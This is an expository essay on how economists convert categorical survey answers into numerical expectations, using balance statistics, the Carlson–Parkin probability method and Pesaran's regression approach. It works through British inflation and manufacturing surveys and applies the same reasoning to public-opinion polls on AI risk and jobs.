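# Converting qualitative survey answers about AI progress into numerical expectations

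## What a categorical answer reveals and what it hides

Many surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) record answers in words. Respondents tick "likely", "very concerned" or "faster than expected", and the pollster publishes the share who ticked each. *Survey Expectations* (Pesaran and Weale, 2005), a review of the field, traces economists' use of such answers to 1944, when the US Department of Agriculture surveyed consumers about their expectations. Since the early 1950s, economists have also tried to use the shares to estimate the numbers people had in mind, such as how much inflation they expected on average and how much their expectations differed. They call this quantification, or conversion.

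A September 2026 poll about AI illustrates the difficulty. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results of the *Politico* poll, which the London firm Public First conducted online with 2,064 US adults. When asked about the risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity, 17% chose "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate".

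For someone in that 26%, "moderate" could mean a probability of 5%, 30% or 50%, or it could be a noncommittal choice of the middle option. "Significant" is just as hard to convert, because a risk depends on both how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. Someone who gives human extinction a one in fifty chance might reasonably call that risk significant. "Eventually" also leaves the date open.

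### The number behind the tick

The standard treatment assumes that each respondent has an unobserved number, which statisticians call a latent variable. In the *Politico* case, it is the person's probability that AI destroys humanity. The respondent's answer changes from one category to the next when the latent variable passes a certain value, called a threshold.

Suppose that Ana and Ben both put the probability of an AI disaster at 10%. Ana starts to use "moderate" at 5% and "significant" at 20%, so she ticks "moderate". Ben starts to use "moderate" at 3% and "significant" at 8%, so he ticks "significant". The published table shows different answers, although their estimates are the same. Cara has Ben's thresholds but puts the probability at 6%, so she ticks "moderate" like Ana, although her estimate is little more than half of Ana's. If thresholds vary haphazardly from person to person,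 some of the resulting error averages out in a large sample. If they differ between groups, such as experts and laypeople or two countries, it doesn't, and the groups can appear to disagree about AI when they only use the words differently, which is called a scale-use difference.

Questions about change have two thresholds, one on each side of zero. Henzel and Wollmershäuser (2005), in *An Alternative to the Carlson-Parkin Method*, describe a survey in which the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, asked experts around the world whether the inflation rate would be higher, about the same or lower by the end of the next six months. An expert who expects a tiny rise still answers "about the same". The range of expected changes that get this answer, from the lower threshold to the upper, is the indifference interval. For illustration, Henzel and Wollmershäuser set it at 0.2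 percentage points either way. If inflation is 2%, an expert who expects 2.1% then answers "about the same", while experts who expect 2.3% and 9% both answer "higher", because that category has no upper limit.

It is also unclear which number respondents use to choose an answer. Das and Donkers, whose 1999 work Pesaran and Weale discuss, pointed out that questionnaires give no precise instructions on this. People might tick the box that contains their mean expectation, their median, or the outcome they think most likely. If an economist sees a 60% chance that inflation stays the same and a 40% chance that it rises by two points, her median and most likely outcome are both no change, but her mean is a rise of 0.8 points, so she could honestly tick either "no change" or "rise".

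### Four answer formats

How much of this remains hidden depends on how the pollster asks. The up/same/down format, which ifo used for inflation, fixes one point on the scale, because a respondent who answers "higher" expects a change above zero. The size of the change and the width of the indifference interval stay unknown, and sometimes the starting point does too. *Measurement of perceived and expected inflation* (Łyziak, 2010) gives the example of the European Commission's consumer question. One of its answers is that prices will "rise faster than at present", so the meaning depends on how fast each consumer thinks prices are rising now. A poll question about AI has a similar problem. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked 1,397 US adults whether AI was developing faster than they had expected, and *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) puts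 the "faster" group at 51%. Each respondent compares AI's progress with their own earlier expectation, which no one recorded at the time.

Words for likelihood or concern, such as "moderate", "significant" and "almost certain", can be ranked but lack even a fixed point at zero. With concern, it is also unclear what latent variable the answer measures. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), the September follow-up, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A person can be very concerned because they think the threat is probable, because they think it is improbable but dreadful, or because they tend to worry. Thresholds can convert these answers into probabilities only if one first assumes that concern tracks probability.

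Some questionnaires print a numerical range beside each word, such as "unlikely (10–40%)". If respondents go by the figures, they all use the same thresholds, and Ana and Ben tick the same box. We still don't know where in the range each person's estimate falls, which matters a good deal when the range is as wide as 10 to 40%. But someone with a settled idea of what "unlikely" means may tick the word and barely glance at the figures.

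A pollster can instead ask for a number, so that analysts don't have to guess the thresholds between categories. Joseph Livingston, a journalist, began asking economists for numerical inflation forecasts in 1946. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks for probabilities and years, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of its 2023 round, with 2,778 researchers. But readers can't tell from a single figure whether it is a mean, a median or a most likely value, or how sure the respondent is of it. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, a US survey of economic forecasters, partly fixes this by asking respondents for the probability of each of several ranges of inflation or growth, which together describe a whole distribution. Even then, Pesaran and Weale warn that a more precise answer is not necessarily more accurate.

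### The balance statistic

Three shares that change at once are hard to track across surveys, so institutes usually reduce them to one figure. The most common is the balance statistic, the share answering "up" minus the share answering "down". Anderson used it in 1952, and Theil gave a rationale for it the same year.

The ifo Institute long published the balance on a different scale. For its World Economic Survey, which ran from 1981 to 2019 according to ifo Institute's *ifo World Economic Survey (WES)*, staff graded each "higher" as 9, each "about the same" as 5 and each "lower" as 1, then averaged the grades for each country. If 40% of experts answer "higher", 50% "about the same" and 10% "lower", the average grade is 6.2. The balance is 40 − 10 = 30 points, or 0.30, and the average grade always equals 5 plus four times that fraction. A grade of 6.2 therefore does not correspond to 6.2%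 inflation, or to any other amount of inflation.

In 2017 ifo replaced its grades with balances that run from −100 to +100. In *Innovations to the ifo World Economic Survey*, Garnitz and Wollmershäuser (2017) illustrate the balance with 20 experts, of whom five call their country's economy good, eight satisfactory and seven bad. The balance is −10, because five minus seven is −2, which is −10% of 20. A panel with 18 "satisfactory" answers and two "bad" ones would also have a balance of −10. A reader who sees only the balance can't tell the divided first panel from the nearly unanimous second.

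Pesaran and Weale show that a balance tracks the average expectation if the rises and falls people have in mind are the same size and that size stays constant over time. If the 40/50/10 split describes firms' expectations for output, and every "up" means +2%, every "down" −2% and every "same" zero, the average expectation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6%. This is 2% times the balance of 0.30, so any change in the balance produces a proportional change in the average. But if the falls are 8% each, because the few pessimistic firms are facing closure, the average drops to zero while the balance stays at 0.30. If instead everyone's rises and falls double to 4% the following year, and the answer shares stay the same, the average doubles but the balance doesn't change. Łyziak likewise points out that identical answer shares can go with very different expected inflation rates in a high-inflation country and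 a low-inflation one, and concludes that balances are a useful summary of opinion but should not be used as a substitute for expected inflation.

The same caution applies to AI and jobs. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March 2026 survey, 7% of adults thought AI was likely to increase the number of job opportunities, 70% thought it would decrease them and 18% expected not much difference, giving a balance of −63. Eleven months earlier the shares were 13%, 56% and 24%, a balance of −43. More people now expect losses, but the balance can show whether Americans expect *larger* losses on average only if a typical "decrease" meant the same amount in both years. The people who have started to expect a decrease may foresee a slight dip, or those who already expected one may now foresee a collapse.

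Longer answer scales need a weight for every answer, and any choice of weights is an assumption about how much larger one answer is than another. One common scheme for the European Commission's five price answers uses 1, ½, 0, −½ and −1. If the result is read as a measure of expected inflation, this scheme implies that people who choose the top answer expect exactly twice as much inflation as people who choose the next one. Pollsters also make such choices without using a formula. The Quinnipiac University Poll headline that 73% of Americans are concerned about human survival counts "very" and "somewhat" concerned equally.

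Balances can still be informative. Garnitz and Wollmershäuser compared ifo's economic climate, which combines the balances for the present situation and for the next six months, with growth in 56 countries between 1989 and 2015. A climate reading ten points higher was associated with growth 0.34 percentage points higher relative to the country's trend. They could estimate this relationship only because statistical offices publish growth figures to compare with the climate readings.

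### Disagreement and uncertainty

Answer shares hold information about disagreement, which is the spread of expectations across respondents, but not about uncertainty, which is the spread of one respondent's own probability distribution over possible outcomes.

Disagreement between forecasters can be large when individual uncertainty is small, and vice versa. Suppose a hundred forecasters all expect growth to pick up by one point, but each concedes that it could as easily turn out five points better or worse than that. All of them answer "up", so there is no disagreement, but each forecaster is very uncertain. If instead fifty are sure of a three-point rise and fifty are sure of a three-point fall, the answers are as divided as they can be, even though no one is uncertain. With some assumptions about thresholds, one can estimate disagreement from the share of forecasters giving each answer,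 but not how uncertain each forecaster is.

Researchers have used the Survey of Professional Forecasters to test how well disagreement between forecasters can substitute for individual uncertainty, because the survey shows both. Zarnowitz and Lambros found in 1987 that the dispersion of forecasts understated the uncertainty that forecasters reported. In 2003, Giordani and Söderlind found that disagreement had a correlation with average individual uncertainty of 0.60 for inflation and 0.44 for output, and called it a fairly good proxy. Pesaran and Weale, who review both studies, are less enthusiastic. A correlation of 0.60 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and these were professionals forecasting familiar quantities a short way ahead.

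For a yes-or-no event, a person's probability also shows how uncertain they are. Someone who gives AI a 50% chance of destroying humanity is as uncertain as possible about the outcome, while someone who gives it 1% is nearly sure it won't happen. A conversion that could recover individual probabilities would therefore recover this uncertainty too. A single estimate of a date or growth rate doesn't show how uncertain the respondent is, so the pollster has to ask a further question. That question can also be qualitative. The Confederation of British Industry, for example, asks firms whether uncertainty about demand is holding back their investment plans.

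### Why ask in words at all

Surveys still offer categorical answers, despite the information they lose, partly because they are convenient for respondents. Participation in ifo's survey was voluntary, and Henzel and Wollmershäuser explain that experts might well have stopped replying if they had to supply exact forecasts for growth, inflation, interest rates, exchange rates and share prices. People who stop replying are unlikely to be a random selection, so asking for numbers can bias the sample as well as shrink it.

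Pesaran argued in 1984 that, to the extent that expectations are "attitudes or states of mind" rather than worked-out forecasts, ordinal answers should contain less measurement error than answers to direct requests for a figure. A shopper may sense that prices are picking up without having a percentage in mind. If pressed for one, she will give it, but she may have made it up on the spot.

In 2004 the economist Charles Manski, who has designed surveys that ask people for probabilities, reviewed such surveys and came to a different view. He concluded that respondents by and large answer them informatively. He and Jeff Dominitz had asked American households for the chance that their income over the next year would fall below each of four amounts, and the answers were a reasonable guide to what the households went on to earn. Manski limited his claim to events of personal significance, however.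 People have years of experience with their own pay but none with human extinction or with machines that outperform every worker, so Pesaran's worry about invented precision looks stronger for questions about those events.

Surveys will keep collecting answers in words, and economists have several methods for converting such answers into numbers. The best known, the probability approach, assumes a shape for the distribution of expectations and estimates its average and width from the share of respondents giving each answer. Every method needs information from outside those shares to determine how big an "up" is. This can be a record of past outcomes, an assumption that people are right on average, or numerical answers from the same respondents. For any AI survey that reports its results in words, one has to ask which of these is available, what numbers a conversion would yield, and whether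 readers would learn more from them than from the plain percentages.

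## British households' price expectations: the Carlson–Parkin method

In the early 1970s the polling company Gallup was asking people in Britain whether they expected prices to go up, go down or stay the same. In *Inflation expectations*, Carlson and Parkin (1975) turned the share giving each answer into a series of expected inflation rates. Thirty years later, Henzel and Wollmershäuser described the Carlson–Parkin method as the most widely used way of converting such answers.

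In 1952, Theil justified the balance statistic for the ifo Institute's monthly survey of German firms by treating each answer as the result of an unseen number crossing a threshold. Carlson and Parkin, and separately Knöbl in 1974, rediscovered this probability approach and used it to estimate expected inflation.

### From shares to a mean and a spread

The method assumes that households' expected inflation rates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The center of the curve is the average expectation, and its width is the disagreement between households. The two thresholds, which Carlson and Parkin placed equally far from zero at +λ and −λ, divide the curve into three parts, one for each answer. The size of each part is the share of households that gave that answer, and the method uses these shares to calculate the center and width.

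Call the share answering "up" U and the share answering "down" D. On a normal curve, the share of people below a point fixes how far that point lies from the mean, counted in standard deviations. Statisticians write this relationship as Φ⁻¹. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, because half of the people lie below the mean, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The two shares therefore give the positions of the two thresholds:

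r = Φ⁻¹(1 − U) = (λ − mean) / spread

f = Φ⁻¹(D) = (−λ − mean) / spread

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the mean and leaves r − f = 2λ / spread. Adding them removes λ and leaves r + f = −2 × mean / spread. Rearranging gives the two results:

spread = 2λ / (r − f)

mean = λ (f + r) / (f − r)

Henzel and Wollmershäuser illustrate the method with a panel in which 40% of experts expect the inflation rate to be higher, 50% about the same and 10% lower, with λ at 0.2 percentage points. Since 60% of the experts lie below the upper threshold, r is Φ⁻¹(0.6), or 0.25. Since 10% lie below the lower threshold, f is Φ⁻¹(0.1), or −1.28. The thresholds are 1.53 standard deviations apart, and this distance equals 0.4 points, so one standard deviation is 0.26 points. The mean expected change lies a quarter of a standard deviation below the upper threshold, at 0.13 points. If inflation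 is now 2%, these experts expect 2.13% on average.

The experts were asked about the inflation rate, so the analyst has to add the result to the current rate. Gallup asked about prices, so the mean is already an expected inflation rate.

The thresholds don't have to be symmetric. If the lower one is at a and the upper one at b, the formulas become:

spread = (b − a) / (r − f)

mean = (b f − a r) / (f − r)

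Suppose the same experts answer "higher" only if they expect a rise of at least 0.3 points, but answer "lower" if they expect a fall of at least 0.1. The spread stays at 0.26, but the mean rises from 0.13 to 0.23. An analyst can't determine from the answer shares which pair of thresholds is right.

### Why three categories fit so neatly

The three shares add up to 100%, so only two of them are free to vary. A normal distribution also has two unknowns, its mean and its spread. Pesaran and Weale point out that Carlson and Parkin used the two free shares to determine these two unknowns. A normal distribution therefore fits any three shares exactly, as long as none is zero, so the shares from a single survey cannot be evidence against it.

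If respondents can answer only "up" or "down", the survey gives one independent share, which is enough to estimate only one unknown. With 60% answering "up" and the threshold at zero, the mean is about a quarter of a standard deviation above zero. That could be 0.1% or 5%, depending on how much people disagree. Analysts therefore have to assume a standard deviation and hold it constant, so they treat every change in the shares as a change in the mean.

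Five answers cause the opposite problem. Suppose the 40% who answer "higher" can choose between "slightly higher" and "much higher", and that "much higher" starts at 0.5 points. The curve from the example, with its mean of 0.13 and spread of 0.26, implies that 8% of experts will choose "much higher". If 15% do, no normal curve fits all the shares with these thresholds. The analyst can restore the fit by moving the top threshold down to 0.4 for that survey, but next quarter's shares will probably require a different value. Pesaran and Weale conclude that analysts of a five-answer survey can't hold the thresholds constant over time. At most they can keep each survey's thresholds as close as possible to their average. Alternatively, the analyst can accept an imperfect fit and treat it as a sign that the bell curve may be wrong, a check that isn't possible with a three-answer survey.

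Sometimes the wording of the extra answers lets the analyst calculate the scale instead of guessing λ. D'Elia (2005), in *Using the results of qualitative surveys in quantitative analysis*, discusses the European Commission's consumer question, whose five answers run from prices falling slightly, through staying stable, to rising more slowly than, as fast as or faster than now. The "stable" answer is centered on zero and the "same rate" answer on current inflation, which gives two known points on the scale. Suppose that 3%, 12%, 15%, 45% and 25% of consumers choose the five answers, respectively. On a normal curve, the middle of "stable" is then 1.46 standard deviations below the mean and the middle of "same rate" is 0.08 above it. If inflation is 3%, those 1.53 standard deviations span three percentage points, so the standard deviation is about 2 points and the average expectation about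 2.9%. This method assumes that consumers know the current inflation rate.

The number of answer options can change the results a great deal. Batchelor and Orr (1988), in *Inflation Expectations Revisited*, extended the method to questions with four and five options and built a monthly series for British consumers from 1961 to 1985. This series moved very differently over time from Carlson and Parkin's original.

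### Past inflation supplies the scale

With three answers, λ remains unknown. Carlson and Parkin fixed it with the unbiasedness assumption, which is that people's expectations were right on average over the whole sample. If the average expectation must equal average inflation, then:

λ = (sum of actual inflation rates) / (sum of the values of (f + r) / (f − r))

If three surveys give values of 1, 2 and 3 for the ratio (f + r) / (f − r), and inflation averaged 6% over the period, then λ must be 3, because the ratios average 2. The expected inflation rates are 3%, 6% and 9%. If inflation had averaged 10%, λ would be 5 and the same answers would convert to 5%, 10% and 15%. The third rate is three times the first in both cases because the official inflation record changes only the scale of the series, and the survey answers determine the rates relative to one another.

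The calculated λ is also a rough check on the resulting series. If λ is 3, a household expecting prices to rise by 2.9% would answer "stay the same". If that seems implausible, there is reason to doubt the series too. λ can even be negative when respondents expect movement in the wrong direction for years.

There is evidence against this assumption. In *Are UK inflation expectations rational?*, Bakhshi and Yates (1998) tested inflation expectations from a Gallup survey of British employees and concluded that the employees systematically overestimated inflation. Suppose such employees expect 5% on average over a period when inflation averages 4%. The Carlson–Parkin method would set λ a fifth too low and produce an average expectation of 4%, which would hide the employees' error. The converted series therefore cannot show whether people expect too much inflation or too little, which is one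 of the main things economists want to know about expectations. It can still show whether expectations rose and fell at the right times.

Because λ depends on the whole sample, adding new years changes old results. An unexpected burst of inflation raises the average that expectations have to match, which raises every earlier estimate even though the earlier answers haven't changed. D'Elia notes that analysts can use a sliding sample instead, but λ then changes as the window moves.

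The unbiasedness assumption also requires a record of outcomes, which Britain has for inflation. No such record exists for the probability that AI destroys humanity, so an analyst could not use the assumption to find out what *Politico*'s respondents meant by a "moderate" risk.

### What has to be true

Taken together, the method relies on these assumptions:

1. Each respondent has one expected figure in mind and compares it with the thresholds. Carlson and Parkin took this to be the median of the person's own probability distribution, while Henzel and Wollmershäuser use the mean.
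2. Respondents form their expectations independently, and those expectations all come from the same distribution.
3. That distribution is normal.
4. All respondents have the same thresholds.
5. The thresholds stay the same from survey to survey.
6. The upper and lower thresholds are equally far from zero.
7. Expectations are right on average over the sample.
8. The sample is large enough for its shares to be close to those in the population.
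9. People who answer "don't know" have much the same expectations as everyone else, if the analyst leaves them out.

The formula still gives the right mean when thresholds differ from person to person, as long as they are normally distributed and independent of what people expect. It does overstate disagreement, because it counts differences in how people use words as differences in what they believe. With a true spread of 0.20 points and thresholds that vary with a standard deviation of 0.15, the formula gives a spread of 0.25. A shift in thresholds that all respondents share is a more serious problem. If everyone becomes less sensitive to small price rises when inflation is high, the method converts the answers with the wrong λ, and a larger sample doesn't correct the error.

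The case for normality is also weaker than it looks. Henzel and Wollmershäuser appeal to the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many small, independent influences tends toward a normal distribution. Households' expectations would be normally distributed if each were such a sum. But households hear the same news and shop in the same chains, and a few dramatic stories about prices may lead one group to expect far more inflation than the rest.

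### Empty categories and small panels

The formula fails when any answer gets no responses. A normal curve has no endpoints, so if nobody answers "down", the lower threshold must be infinitely far from the mean. If nobody answers "the same", the two thresholds fall on the same point of the curve and the spread becomes infinite.

Henzel and Wollmershäuser avoid this problem by adding 1/(2n + 1) to the empty category's share, where n is the number of respondents, and subtracting the same amount from the opposite category. If none of ten experts answers "higher", five answer "about the same" and five answer "lower", the correction moves 1/21, or 4.8%, from "lower" to "higher". That is 0.48 of an expert, which still rounds to zero. If "about the same" is the empty category, they take half of the added share from "higher" and half from "lower".

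The correction produces a number, but that number may mean very little. In July 1996 all 16 of ifo's Italian experts expected lower inflation. After the correction, which in a unanimous panel splits the 1/(2n + 1) between the two empty categories, the formula gives an expected fall of about 14λ. With 1,000 unanimous experts, it would give about 36λ. The difference comes entirely from the size of the correction. Henzel and Wollmershäuser found that the Italian figure remained an outlier. An outlier also affects the estimates for other quarters, because every ratio enters the sum that determines λ.

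Nearly empty categories can also produce odd results. This is a particular risk with questions about the price level, because few people expect prices to fall when inflation is high. If 950 of 1,000 households answer "up", 40 "the same" and 10 "down", the estimate of expected inflation is 5.8λ. If nine of the ten then switch from "down" to "the same", the estimate should rise slightly, but it falls to 3.3λ. With almost no one below the lower threshold, the fitted curve is much narrower, so its mean has to be closer to the upper threshold to leave 95% of households above it.

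D'Elia warns that the series can become very volatile when few people answer "the same", because the denominator f − r is then close to zero. In October 2000, 13 of ifo's French experts expected higher inflation, 7 expected lower inflation and one expected no change. The formula turns these answers into an expected rise of 5.7λ. If one expert had answered "about the same" instead of "higher", it would have given 2.4λ.

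Löffler (1999), in *Refining the Carlson–Parkin method*, measured this kind of error with Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeatedly draws artificial samples and converts each one. Pesaran and Weale conclude from these simulations that the sampling error can be considerable in small samples even when the distribution has the assumed shape. In the 40/50/10 example, with λ known to be 0.2, a standard approximation gives a standard error of 0.07 points for 20 respondents and 0.01 for 1,000. The estimate is only 0.13, so 20 answers are barely enough to distinguish an expected rise from no change. About one in eight panels of 20 would also contain no one who answers "lower".

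### Does the bell curve matter?

Many economists have tried to improve the method by replacing the normal distribution. Some used the logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but more people far from the center, and others used Student's t, which can have even more. D'Elia also considers the uniform distribution, which spreads expectations evenly between a lowest and a highest value. The mean is then λ times the balance, divided by the share answering "the same". If the width of the distribution stays constant, the mean is proportional to the balance, so the balance is a special case of the probability approach.

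The table converts two invented surveys of price expectations, with shares listed as up/same/down. The last column uses the value of λ that follows if these two surveys are the whole sample and inflation averaged 6%.

| Assumed distribution | Mean for 40/50/10 | Mean for 95/4/1 | Both means after setting λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.60λ | 23.5λ | 0.3% and 11.7% |
| Normal | 0.67λ | 5.8λ | 1.2% and 10.8% |
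| Logistic | 0.69λ | 4.6λ | 1.6% and 10.4% |

The choice of distribution hardly matters for the first survey but matters a great deal for the second, because nearly everyone in it gives the same answer and the result depends on the shape of the thin tail. Setting λ then removes much of the difference, because all three series must average 6%. The normal and logistic versions end up within half a percentage point of each other. This fits D'Elia's argument that the choice can strongly affect the level and variability of the series but has little effect on its general profile, so different versions turn at almost the same times.

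Lolić and Sorić (2018), in *A critical re-examination of the Carlson–Parkin method*, compared 2,688 versions of the method. They found that changing the distribution, the focus of much of the earlier research, brought only minor gains in forecasting accuracy. The assumption of unbiased expectations and the number of answer categories mattered most.

They judged the converted series by how well it forecast inflation, though, and a series that forecasts well doesn't necessarily match what people expected. If households wrongly expected 10% inflation, a conversion that correctly gave 10% would score worse than one that gave a lower figure, closer to the true rate. Judging the conversion itself requires numerical expectations from the same respondents.

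Lolić and Sorić also tried to avoid the usual assumptions by using the central bank's inflation target as a guide to what people regard as "moderate" inflation. This replaces a record of past outcomes with a published figure, but it works only if people have the target in mind when they answer.

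## British manufacturers: learning the value of "up" from reports about the past

In 1984 M. Hashem Pesaran proposed the regression approach, which sets the scale without assuming that expectations are right on average. The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), an employers' organization, asks manufacturers whether their output has risen, fallen or stayed the same over the past few months, and what they expect over the next few. Official statisticians publish how much manufacturing output actually changed. An analyst can therefore work out how much growth usually goes with a given share of "up" answers about the past, and apply the result to the answers about the future.

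### From past answers to expected growth

Pesaran assumed that firms reporting a rise have grown by α percent on average, that firms reporting a fall have shrunk by β percent, and that firms answering "the same" add roughly nothing. Individual firms scatter around these averages, but in a large sample the scatter cancels out. If U and D are the shares reporting rises and falls, average growth is:

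x ≈ αU − βD

Suppose that in spring 40% of firms report a rise and 10% a fall, and official growth is 0.8%. In autumn the shares are 20% and 30%, and output shrinks by 0.6%. Only α = 3 and β = 4 fit both quarters, since 3 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.8 and 3 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.6. If 30% of firms now expect a rise and 20% a fall, they expect growth of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1% on average. With dozens of real quarters, no pair of values fits them all, so the regression gives the pair with the smallest sum of squared errors.

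Pesaran and Wright (1991), in *Using and assessing CBI data at the Bank of England*, did this for 56 quarters between 1975 and 1989. (B. Pesaran is a different person from the Pesaran who devised the approach.) They estimated α at 7.02 and β at 8.09, so the 30/20 split would convert to growth of about 0.5%. The resulting expectations had a correlation of 0.62 with actual output growth, almost the same as the 0.61 for a Carlson–Parkin series.

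Pesaran and Wright also set the Carlson–Parkin threshold, λ, using firms' reports about the past. Either method can therefore use past reports to set the scale, and the results can still reveal that expectations are biased. Both methods put the average expected price rise at 2.7% a quarter, while prices actually rose by 2.2%.

### Rises and falls of different sizes

When α and β are equal, the formula becomes α(U − D), which is the balance statistic multiplied by a constant. Comparing the estimates of α and β therefore tests whether the balance is good enough. For output, Pesaran and Wright found that the gap between 7.02 and 8.09 was within sampling error. For prices, they estimated α at 5.99 and β at only 0.43. Taken literally, the estimate of β means that firms that cut prices cut them by less than half a percent, but it is so imprecise that β could be zero or several times larger. Probably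 too few firms cut prices in those inflationary years to estimate β precisely.

*Quantifying survey data*, a 1997 Bank of England article by Cunningham, gives a reason to expect some asymmetry. It treats "the same" as the range of changes that a firm can't confidently tell from zero. If a firm's output usually grows by 2% a quarter, a small rise is more common than a small fall. Cunningham argues that the range must then stretch further below zero than above it, for instance from −1.5% to +1%, to cover equally probable changes on each side. A fall would have to be larger than a rise before firms reported it, so β would be larger than α.

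The Bank's researchers rejected symmetry for most of the survey questions they tested. For manufacturing output, the balance underestimated growth by 0.4 percentage points on average, though adding a constant to the equation removed most of the problem. Driver and Urga (2004), in *Transforming Qualitative Survey Data*, tested six CBI questions and found the balance satisfactory for investment, output and exports, but not for employment, prices or costs.

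The probability approach leads to the same formula if growth rates are spread evenly between q points below the average and q points above it. With a lower threshold at −a and an upper one at b, Mitchell, Mouratidis and Weale (2004), in *The impact of survey aggregation methods on the quality of business survey*, derive:

α = 2q(q − a) / (2q − a − b)

β = 2q(q − b) / (2q − a − b)

With Cunningham's thresholds and q at 4 points, α is 3.6 and β is 4.4. An analyst who keeps α and β fixed assumes that q, and therefore the disagreement between firms, never changes. Carlson and Parkin's formula instead re-estimates that disagreement from each survey.

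The regression approach does handle extra answers easily. If firms can report sharp and modest rises separately, each answer gets its own coefficient. But estimating each extra coefficient takes data, and an answer that firms rarely choose will be as hard to value as the price cuts were.

### Outcomes that average close to zero

Carlson and Parkin calculated λ by dividing average inflation by the average of their survey ratio. This works poorly for a variable that rises and falls around zero, because both averages are then small and a little noise in either changes λ a lot. For example, if the averages are 0.10 and 0.05, λ is 2, but sampling error that raises the second average to 0.10 would reduce λ to 1.

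Breitung (2008), in *Assessing the Rationality of Survey Expectations*, showed formally that the estimator needs far more data to reach a given precision when the target's mean is near zero. For example, growth averaged 0.3% a quarter in Pesaran and Wright's output figures, and dividing the averages gave a λ of 1.96. A rough calculation from their results puts the standard error at about 1.3. When they instead regressed growth on the same survey ratios, they got 3.17. The standard error was smaller, at 0.45, because a regression also uses the swings between quarters.

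Breitung then compared methods for converting answers to a survey by ZEW, a German research institute, that asks about changes in the inflation rate. A regression version of Carlson–Parkin fitted actual changes best. But the lagged inflation rate helped predict the remaining errors, so either the respondents neglected information they already had or the conversion distorted their expectations.

### Does "up" mean the same for the future?

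Applying α and β to expectations assumes that firms use the same thresholds for the future as for the past. Cunningham doubts this because firms are less sure about the future than about the past, so they may need to expect a larger change before they tick "up" or "down". In the invented example, suppose that a predicted rise means 4.5% growth instead of 3%, and a predicted fall means a 6% decline instead of 4%. A 40/10 split then means expected growth of 1.2%, but the coefficients from the past give only 0.8%, so the converted series would fluctuate less than firms' actual expectations.

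Firms differ in how large a change they still call "the same", even when they report on the past. In an inquiry that the CBI published in 1990, only 11% of respondents said that "the same" covered changes of up to 1%, while over a quarter put the limit somewhere between 4% and 8%. Respondents also compared different periods. About half compared the latest four months with the previous four, 21% compared the start of the four months with the end, and 9% compared with a year earlier.

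The alternative is to relate expected rises and falls directly to the growth that follows. This lets the thresholds for the future differ from those for the past, but it brings back the assumption that expectations are right on average. Cunningham tried both solutions on manufacturing output and got clearly different series. He suggested using both where possible and trusting the results on which they agree.

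The regression approach still partly depends on unbiasedness, because it assumes that firms judge the *past* correctly on average. If firms that grew by 2% believe they grew by 3%, the regression values their "up" at 2%, and it will also convert a sincere expectation of 3% to 2%. This seems a small problem for manufacturers with production records, but a larger one for households judging inflation or people judging whether AI progress has sped up. For AI progress, there may also be no agreed official figure to use as the regression's dependent variable.

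### Reverse regression

Survey shares contain noise from sampling and from careless or inconsistent answers. Noise in an explanatory variable tends to pull its coefficient toward zero, so α and β may come out too small. Cunningham, Richard Smith and Martin Weale therefore reversed the regression, using growth to explain the survey shares. They treated the revised official figures as accurate on average.

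Cunningham's article gives the equations for output between 1981 and 1994. They use log odds, ln(share / (1 − share)), which keep the predicted shares between 0 and 100%:

log odds of a rise = −1.26 + 0.24 × growth

log odds of a fall = −1.26 − 0.27 × growth

At zero growth, both equations predict a share of 22%. Suppose 30% of firms report a rise and 20% a fall, which are log odds of −0.85 and −1.39. Solving the first equation for growth gives 1.7%, and the second gives 0.5%. The analyst combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. Here they are about equally precise, so the final estimate is about 1.1%.

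Cunningham found that reversing the regression made very little difference for British output. It can also give badly wrong estimates when a survey is only weakly related to growth, because the analyst then divides by a slope close to zero. In German data, Mitchell and colleagues obtained a reverse-regression series with a standard deviation of 14.3, against 5.9 for actual growth. Its correlation with growth was 0.41, about the same as for the Carlson–Parkin and Pesaran series.

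### Converting one firm at a time

All these methods start from published shares, so every firm's "up" counts for the same amount. James Mitchell, Smith and Weale instead used the CBI's records of individual firms. In the simplest version, the analyst replaces each of a firm's "up" answers with the average national output growth in the quarters when that firm answered "up". The analyst converts "same" and "down" answers in the same way, then averages the figures across firms.

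Suppose that growth averaged 1.2% when firm A answered "up" and −0.8% when it answered "down", but 0.3% whatever firm B answered. Then only A's replies will affect the estimate. Because many firms resemble B, the combined series varies less than official growth, and the analyst has to rescale it to make the variation match.

Mitchell and colleagues tested this approach in four countries. When they used British firms' expectations to forecast quarters outside the estimation period, the typical error was between 2.1 and 3.0 points, depending on how long a record they required from each firm. The methods based on shares had errors of 3.3 to 3.9. The gain was small in Germany, and the firm-level forecasts were worse in Sweden.

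However, this procedure can improve forecasts while measuring expectations less accurately. If a firm habitually answers "up" just before a downturn, the procedure converts its optimistic answer into a low number.

*Quantification of Qualitative Firm-Level Survey Data* (Mitchell, Smith and Weale, 2002) drops the assumption that thresholds stay constant over time. In work that Pesaran and Weale review, the same three economists sorted firms by whether their previous answer was "up", "same" or "down", and estimated separate equations for the shares of rises and falls in each group. They found evidence that a firm's thresholds depend on its previous answer. Two surveys with identical shares can therefore imply different growth rates if the firms' previous answers differed. The separate equations also removed much of the quarter-to-quarter pattern in the errors, which suggests that the usual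 equations err partly because they ignore firms' earlier answers.

### The same firms' words and figures

National growth is only a rough check on what an individual firm means by "up". For a closer check, Lui, Mitchell and Weale (2010), in *Qualitative Business Surveys*, matched 807 manufacturers' CBI answers from 2000 to 2004 with the turnover the same firms reported to the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

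Firms' answers did reflect their earlier turnover growth. After Lui and colleagues limited extreme values, turnover growth two months before the survey month averaged 2.6% at firms answering "up", 0.1% at firms answering "same" and -1.2% at firms answering "down". Growth in the survey month itself showed no such pattern, partly because firms returned their forms before the month was over. The comparison is imperfect because the CBI asks about output and the ONS about sales, and a firm can meet extra orders from stock.

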